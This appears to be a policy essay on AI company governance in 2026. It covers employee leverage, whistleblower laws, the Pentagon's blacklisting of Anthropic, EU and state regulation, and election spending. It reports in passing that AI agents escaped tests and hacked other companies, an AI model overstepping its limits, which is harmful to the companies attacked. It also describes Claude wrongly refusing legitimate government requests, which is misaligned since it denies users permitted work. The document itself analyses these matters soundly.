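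Employees' position may weaken as AI does more of the work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If a large training run needs at least 15 of a company's 20 specialists, six of them can stop it by refusing to work. If AI agents take over enough of the work that the run needs only five specialists, 16 would have to refuse to stop it.

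### What a delay costs an employee

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which vest (become the employee's own) over several years. At many private companies, some shares vest only when the company lists on a stock exchange.

Suppose an engineer has $2 million of unvested shares and plans to sell them at the listing. The company then delays a model by a year to make it safer, which also delays the listing by a year. A rival catches up, the share price falls by 20 percent, and she gets $1.6 million a year late. If she had sold on time and earned 5 percent interest, she would have had $2.1 million by then, so the delay costs her $500,000. An outside investor with $2 million spread across the stock market, 1 percent of it in this company, would lose about $4,000.

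If the engineer cared only about money, she would not support the delay unless an immediate release had at least a 24 percent chance of making her shares worthless. For the public, a far smaller chance of catastrophe would justify the delay. Many people join AI companies because they worry about the risks, so not all employees will reason this way. But a board that wants to delay should still expect some opposition from its staff, some of which it could reduce by compensating them. Fully compensating 1,000 such engineers would cost $500 million.

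### OpenAI's exit agreements

Equity also gave OpenAI a way to silence former employees. Until May 2024, it asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. In its paperwork, it threatened those who refused with the loss of vested equity, which they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that spring, refused to sign. He risked nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Vox published the terms on 17 May. Sam Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week the company had withdrawn the threat and released most former employees from their promise.

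OpenAI may never have needed to carry out the threat, because people who signed had a strong reason to stay quiet. Sayidali and colleagues cite a Government Accountability Office report, which found that broad confidentiality agreements discourage employees from reporting problems even when no court would enforce the agreements, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. OpenAI backed down without a regulator forcing it to, because it had to keep recruiting and the publicity was bad. That publicity came only because somebody was prepared to lose a fortune.

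The company also had power over its staff through share sales. Employees of a private company often depend on sales that the company organises to turn their shares into cash, and the company can exclude critics from those sales. Anthropic's listing weakens this kind of power, because its staff can eventually sell vested shares on the exchange without permission.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and SB 53

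In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to give up agreements that ban criticism, to set up anonymous channels to directors, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after those channels had failed. They argued that existing whistleblower laws were inadequate because the laws "focus on illegal activity" and many AI risks were still legal. LawAI, a research institute, says the dispute over the exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers to act.

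California acted first with SB 53, an AI transparency law that took effect in January 2026. It protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework. A smaller group, called "covered employees", are also protected when they report dangers that break no law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that these are people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court may have to decide whether that definition covers a few specialists or much of the staff.

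The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

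Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned California's attorney general in June 2026 that a model might escape a test and hack another company, as happened at Hugging Face in July. That kind of incident would qualify, but the damage in July was apparently far below $1 billion, so the employee would have had to argue that a breach could be much worse. LawAI points out that New York protects people who report a serious danger to even one person.

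SB 53 makes it easier for employees to prove retaliation. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, an employee has to show only that a protected report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Outsiders can rarely establish a company's motive. For example, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of misconduct, which she denies.

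The maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000, about 0.5 percent of what Kokotajlo stood to lose, though an employee who sues can also win damages and legal fees. The law's rules on information may have more effect. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. OpenAI's directors had nothing like this in 2023, though a quarterly report could still reach directors after a release.

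SB 53 does not protect contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models. Legislators removed them from the bill late on, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law does not protect outside testers either, and a developer that dislikes their findings can cut off their access. It also does not expressly protect an employee who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent. One argument for that limit is that a public warning could reveal security flaws to attackers or trade secrets to rivals. But LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, so an employee could follow every rule and reach an official who cannot stop the release.

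### Federal proposals

The main federal bill is the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Republican Chuck Grassley and senators from both parties introduced in May 2025. It would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. They could report a "substantial and specific" danger even if it fell below California's threshold of deaths or damage. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill had not moved in committee by June 2026. That month Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

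Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but find gaps in it. It would make a silencing agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, but it wouldn't punish a company just for imposing one, as federal securities rules do. Such a penalty helps people who haven't yet decided to speak. The bill also doesn't cover unpaid outside testers or explicitly count taking back equity as retaliation, though one added sentence would settle the equity question. Koch's organisation, AIWI (2026), also wants protection for public disclosure when other routes have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

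Congress could also weaken whistleblower protections by overriding state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. Depending on its final wording, such a law could displace parts of SB 53, and employees could lose protection unless the federal protections were at least as strong.

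### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (the use of AI to build better AI). Their reason was that competition puts each company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

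akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, copied the list that day and counted 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By early August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026). An estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, put the share of staff who had signed at 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Senior people were more likely to sign. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

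*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had officially endorsed the letter. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. On the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, instead argued that widely available "personal superintelligence" would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments (*AI's manifesto war*, Axios, 2026). A week later, the leading companies agreed to let the government review their most advanced models under a voluntary framework, which the White House did not plan to publish (Fortune, 2026). President Trump had ordered that framework in June, so the letter didn't cause it.

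The endorsements make the letter poor evidence that employees can restrain their companies. Its signatories asked the government to act and did not ask any employer to make a sacrifice. Even so, 267 of them, or 24 percent, signed anonymously. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the wording played down the risk of human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed but replied that fewer people would have signed a blunter letter. A milder letter signed by chief scientists may do more to persuade officials that the danger is real, though it commits the signatories to less.

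Staff have had less success when they have opposed what their employer wanted. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed another 2026 letter urging the companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*), but Google loosened its limits anyway.

### Speaking out, leaving and refusing work

Employees who disagree with a decision can speak out, leave or refuse to carry it out.

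| | What it reveals | What it costs the employee | Does a rival gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking out | Opinions, and sometimes facts that only insiders know | Little if the employer agrees, possibly the job if not | Only if it slows the company or gives away secrets |
| Leaving | Little, unless the person explains why | Salary and unvested shares, though a new employer may replace them | Yes, if it hires the person |
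| Refusing work | To managers, exactly which project is at issue; to outsiders, often nothing | Possibly the job or a promotion | Yes, if the work stops and the rival continues |

Jacob Coxon, who trained AI models, left two companies in one year. Early in 2026 he took his skills from OpenAI to a rival, Anthropic, because of its reputation for safety, according to *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over ‘Out-of-Control’ AI Fears* (Ramkumar, 2026). On 8 September he quit Anthropic and the industry, so no competitor gained his skills that time. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

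Coxon's posts mainly gave his judgement of the race, so the public learned how worried he was without learning which model posed the concern. They still had some political effect. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) relays a report that his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate safety bill. However, the report relied on unnamed sources, and the summer's hacking incidents had already alarmed Congress. Anthropic went ahead with its listing ten weeks later.

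Refusal is most effective when a few people control a step that the company cannot skip. In 2018, nine Google engineers declined to build a security feature that Google needed to win sensitive military contracts, and the company postponed the feature. Amazon and Microsoft could still compete for the contracts. California's SB 53 protects people who report a danger, and other California law protects those who refuse to break the law, but neither would protect AI researchers who refused lawful work because it seemed reckless.

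### When cautious people leave

Resigning in protest can leave a company less careful. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a reckless release. If 15 of them quit and the company replaces them with people who wouldn't object, managers face half as many objectors. Selling shares in protest has a similar drawback, but researchers are harder to replace than shareholders, so their departure may at least slow the company down.

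The effect of a resignation depends on who leaves. A head of safety who can delay a release loses that power by resigning. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so Anthropic lost little of its ability to catch dangerous ones. Two colleagues who work on safety stayed and publicly backed him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing AI, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Coxon's resignation made their warnings newsworthy, and his own warning was harder to dismiss because people who work on safety supported him.

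But employees can also make excuses for staying. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but kept racing because they believed no rival would be as responsible. That reasoning can justify almost any project, because a less careful competitor can nearly always be found. Leaving to start a more careful company can also intensify the race. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and their company published the first responsible scaling policy. But it also became OpenAI's closest competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, close competition leads both sides to take fewer precautions.

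## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The attorneys general of Delaware and California used state power to get OpenAI to promise more caution, but in early 2026 the federal government pressed Anthropic to promise less. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, so the government declared the company a risk to national security. Two federal courts then disagreed about whether the declaration was legal.

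### Two exceptions to a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system might identify a target and launch a strike by itself. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce these two limits, which existed only in the contract.

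In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up all but two, so the pressure had already weakened its terms before the dispute became public. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months exchanging emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He objected to mass surveillance because AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the military move to another supplier if it preferred one.

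### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was too important to do without.

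Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and banned every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the ban covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic's computing and also sell to the Pentagon. The government later conceded that no statute allowed so broad a ban.

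Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
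|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information system |
| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First decision | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Left it in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
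| Why the government acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it needed one beforehand | Yes, prompt notice and a later chance were enough |

The government may choose its suppliers, but the First Amendment forbids it from punishing a company for its opinions. In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that Anthropic's two limits had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the talks reached the press. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. She struck down the contractor ban and stopped most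 of the agencies involved from carrying out Trump's order.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, concluded that Anthropic was excluded because it refused to sign, not because of its views on AI regulation. This does not fit well with the government's position in California, where it said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. Signing would not have removed that danger. The refusal could still have been evidence of what Anthropic might do, but Lin found nothing to connect an open disagreement over terms with secret sabotage.

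The laws' wording may partly explain the split, since "any person" covers more than "an adversary". The Pentagon told the appeals court in September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought even the broader law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

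On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling, which was still in effect in late September, protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its other dealings with military contractors.

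### Control over a model as a security risk

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, showed that once the military has installed a copy of Claude, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

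The appeals court relied on a kind of influence that Anthropic admits to having. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and to follow a written constitution that states the values it wants the model to have. Katsas wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that he was also concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

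The incidents in the California record are less alarming than that. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In another case, an Anthropic executive talking to a software supplier questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

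A commander still has reason to worry that testing will miss wrongful refusals. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, there is about a 90 percent chance that a test of 1,000 scenarios will reveal no such refusals, yet the military should expect about ten in its next 100,000 requests. Lawfare, a legal publication, argued early in the dispute that the designation went beyond what the law allows, but accepted that the concerns about Claude's reliability were real.

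A clause permitting all lawful uses would not have fixed this, because the refusals come from training, not the contract. The Pentagon would have needed more testing, or a version trained to refuse less. Any developer that trains its models to refuse dangerous requests risks some mistaken refusals. If the ruling stands, developers that want military customers will have a reason to train their models to refuse less. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the decision leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a risk.

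### Who should decide military uses

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but the public has no say over who sits on Anthropic's board or its trust. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the government's case in more measured terms, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the supplier of a system the military depends on should not keep control over lawful uses of it. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception to the limits. A commander under missile attack could not wait for a company's permission. A supplier with worse motives could also use such a power to extract money or help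 a foreign government.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He argued that Anthropic was declining to sell Claude for only two purposes, one of which Claude could not yet perform safely. At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that the government could choose not to buy the product if it didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

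Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (WFMD). If so, Anthropic's limits would have had little effect on the military. But a government can change its plans, and its own lawyers are usually the first to decide what is lawful. For example, AI could combine legally purchased location and shopping records into a profile of every American.

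The democratic argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations, and much weaker against one that openly declines to sell for certain uses. It also supports legislation, since Congress could decide whether the military may use AI for these purposes, and its decision would bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

### What rivals did and what refusing cost

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that deal "safety theater". He was describing a competitor's contract, so his claim does not establish what the deal allows. Google also agreed to let the military use its models for almost any purpose. Some employees of both companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, but the companies' willingness to supply the Pentagon made Anthropic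 easier to replace. Hegseth would have had fewer alternatives if OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same two limits.

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, though the company was smaller when it refused. The threat to its other business was much larger. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the agreement.

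More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions in lost business, according to Defense News. The actual loss may have been much smaller, because the estimate in the California case was a forecast of what would happen if the measures stayed in force, and Lin blocked most of them after 27 days. In April the appeals court described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's stock market listing still went ahead in November.

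Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its revenue came from elsewhere. A startup that earned 80 percent of its revenue from military contractors might have run out of money before a court could help.

### What a protected mission could do

In his account of the negotiations, Lin names Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, but mentions no board vote or action by the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Lin did not need to establish who inside Anthropic made the decision, so the directors may still have approved the refusal in private. The trust could have mattered if Amodei had wanted to give in and the directors it elects had disagreed. Because he wanted to refuse, the episode did not test whether the trust would defend the mission against management.

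Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) would have helped its directors if shareholders had sued over the lost revenue, but it gave them no defence against the government, which can put pressure on a supplier without votes or board seats. Anthropic won in California on free speech, due process and procurement law, which also protect companies that are not PBCs. In Washington, the values that Anthropic trains into Claude became part of the case against it.

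Legal structure also does little to explain which commitments Anthropic kept. On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, the company announced that it was dropping its promise to pause training. The same leaders, under the same structure, gave up that promise because of competition but defied the Pentagon over two military uses. This may be partly because Anthropic could refuse those uses and go on developing its models, whereas a long pause might have let its rivals overtake it. Google, whose founders control it, was also free to refuse the Pentagon but chose not to.

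Anthropic also had a product the government wanted. In April, weeks after the designation, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with uses in cybersecurity. News reports around that time said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

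## Laws on internal governance and the lobbying over them

Legislators can bind every large developer at once, whereas the Pentagon used its power as a customer against a single company. Since 2025, some legislatures have passed laws about how AI companies organise themselves as well as what they sell.

A law can require a company to write a safety policy and penalize it for breaking that policy, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. It can also require the company to name the people responsible for a risk, or give officials the right to see test results and internal reports. Any such law also adds to the directors' duty of oversight.

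### Duties, penalties and enforcers

The European Union, California and New York have the most important laws of this kind.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Those above 10²⁶ training operations | Similar to California's |
| Main duties | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents and risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
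| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
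| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Only the European rules set out in detail who inside a company must answer for serious risk, and they do so in a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, a board committee or similar body oversees the company's handling of these risks. The executives who run research and products manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors them and cannot also run research or product development. An internal auditor or an outside firm checks whether the system works.

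This separates the people who want to launch a model from the people who judge whether it is safe. An executive outside research might have stopped the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, but only if told about it in time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other way.

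California's SB 53 lets each company choose its own governance structure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes their internal governance, and they must follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. But a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The law also encourages vague frameworks, because violations of strict, specific rules are easier to detect.

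New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and fined them up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and cut the fines, which brought the law close to California's.

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. At its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of 3 percent of annual sales at that rate would be about $2 billion, enough to affect a launch decision. A California case could still hurt a company by bringing bad publicity or giving shareholders evidence for a lawsuit against the directors.

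### The first investigations and lawsuits

In October 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other companies. By early December, the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations within weeks, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

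Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the agents' escape. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and the duty to reduce serious risks would mean little if it began only at release. If the companies win this argument, Europe's large fines won't apply to some of the most dangerous things a developer does. California's law is much weaker, but it explicitly covers internal use.

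American states have relied mainly on older consumer protection laws, which forbid companies to mislead or endanger their customers. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 attorneys general began investigating OpenAI, days after it filed to go public. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reported that New York had demanded records on advertising, users' data, the treatment of minors and the company's internal policies. Florida sued OpenAI the same month. Tech Policy Press reported that eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to their complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI defends its protections for young users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

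These suits may cost companies more than the AI-specific laws, because a court can often count each deceived customer as a separate violation. If a state could collect $10,000 for each of 100,000 users, it could ask for $1 billion. A settlement may also change how a company is run by requiring new testing or regular reports to the state. But the suits depend on harm to people who used the product, so a state could hardly bring one over a dangerous model that a company had not released.

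### Amodei's plan for a federal law

Dario Amodei wants the law to cover those models too. He outlined legislation with five main parts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, that the legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
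2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees, as examiners do at large banks.
4. Developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
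5. An agency would set capability thresholds and stop companies from training or deploying models that passed them without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh describes the power to block training, combined with the thresholds, as close to a licence to train. A government could also abuse this power more easily than any other part of the proposal. The Trump administration had already tried to punish Anthropic through procurement law, and an official who could stop a training run could make a much stronger threat. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

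The waiting period aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement. Critics doubt that it would gain much time. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied it to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and a 126-day delay is at most about a third of that. The result depends on the forecasting model, but the reason the delay is short would apply in most forecasts.

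Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version, though it may still use a new model for safety and security work during that time. It also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks companies should stop altogether.

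### Money in the 2026 elections

Whether any such law passes depends partly on who pays to influence Congress. A company that expects a rule to cost it $1 billion has good reason to spend $50 million opposing it, while an ordinary voter who might benefit on net has little reason to spend an evening on it. Companies therefore tend to dominate debates about technical rules unless voters become alarmed or part of the industry changes sides, both of which happened in 2026.

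Two networks of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, did most of the spending. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Public First supports candidates who favour regulation, and in February Anthropic gave $20 million to its advocacy arm. Groups on both sides also spent on state elections, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

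The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million, or 42 percent, went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. These figures come from an analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost in June. The RAISE Act was already law, so defeating him could not prevent it, but other legislators may have taken the spending as a warning. Bores thought the spending had backfired by drawing attention to AI.

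Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on those races and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to closely contested general election races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the groups' change of tactics to a backlash from voters in both parties. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

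Most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate they had spent the most on (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Democrats won both houses of Congress, so many of these Republicans would probably have lost anyway, and Public First overstated the evidence when it called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The results do suggest that AI money couldn't save candidates in a bad year for their party. The Bores race suggests that such money may be more effective in a primary, where fewer people vote, though nobody knows how he would have done without it.

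### The attempt to override state laws

A federal law overriding state rules would help the companies that oppose them more than any single election would. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have banned state AI laws without replacing them with a federal safety law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state's law, but he can order his officials to challenge it in court or withhold some federal money from the state. The House draft of June 2026, which would suspend state laws for three years, had not become law by early December.

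Its chances have worsened since the election. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing their own AI bill, according to Parekh. Trump can veto that bill, so the most likely result for now may be that no federal law passes and states continue to regulate AI.

Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum standards and let most stricter state rules stand. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed somewhat more federal control, with states keeping their powers over matters such as child safety but not over the specific safety functions covered by federal law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on safety rules but sees room for uniform federal rules on more ordinary questions, such as labelling AI content.

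### The charge of regulatory capture

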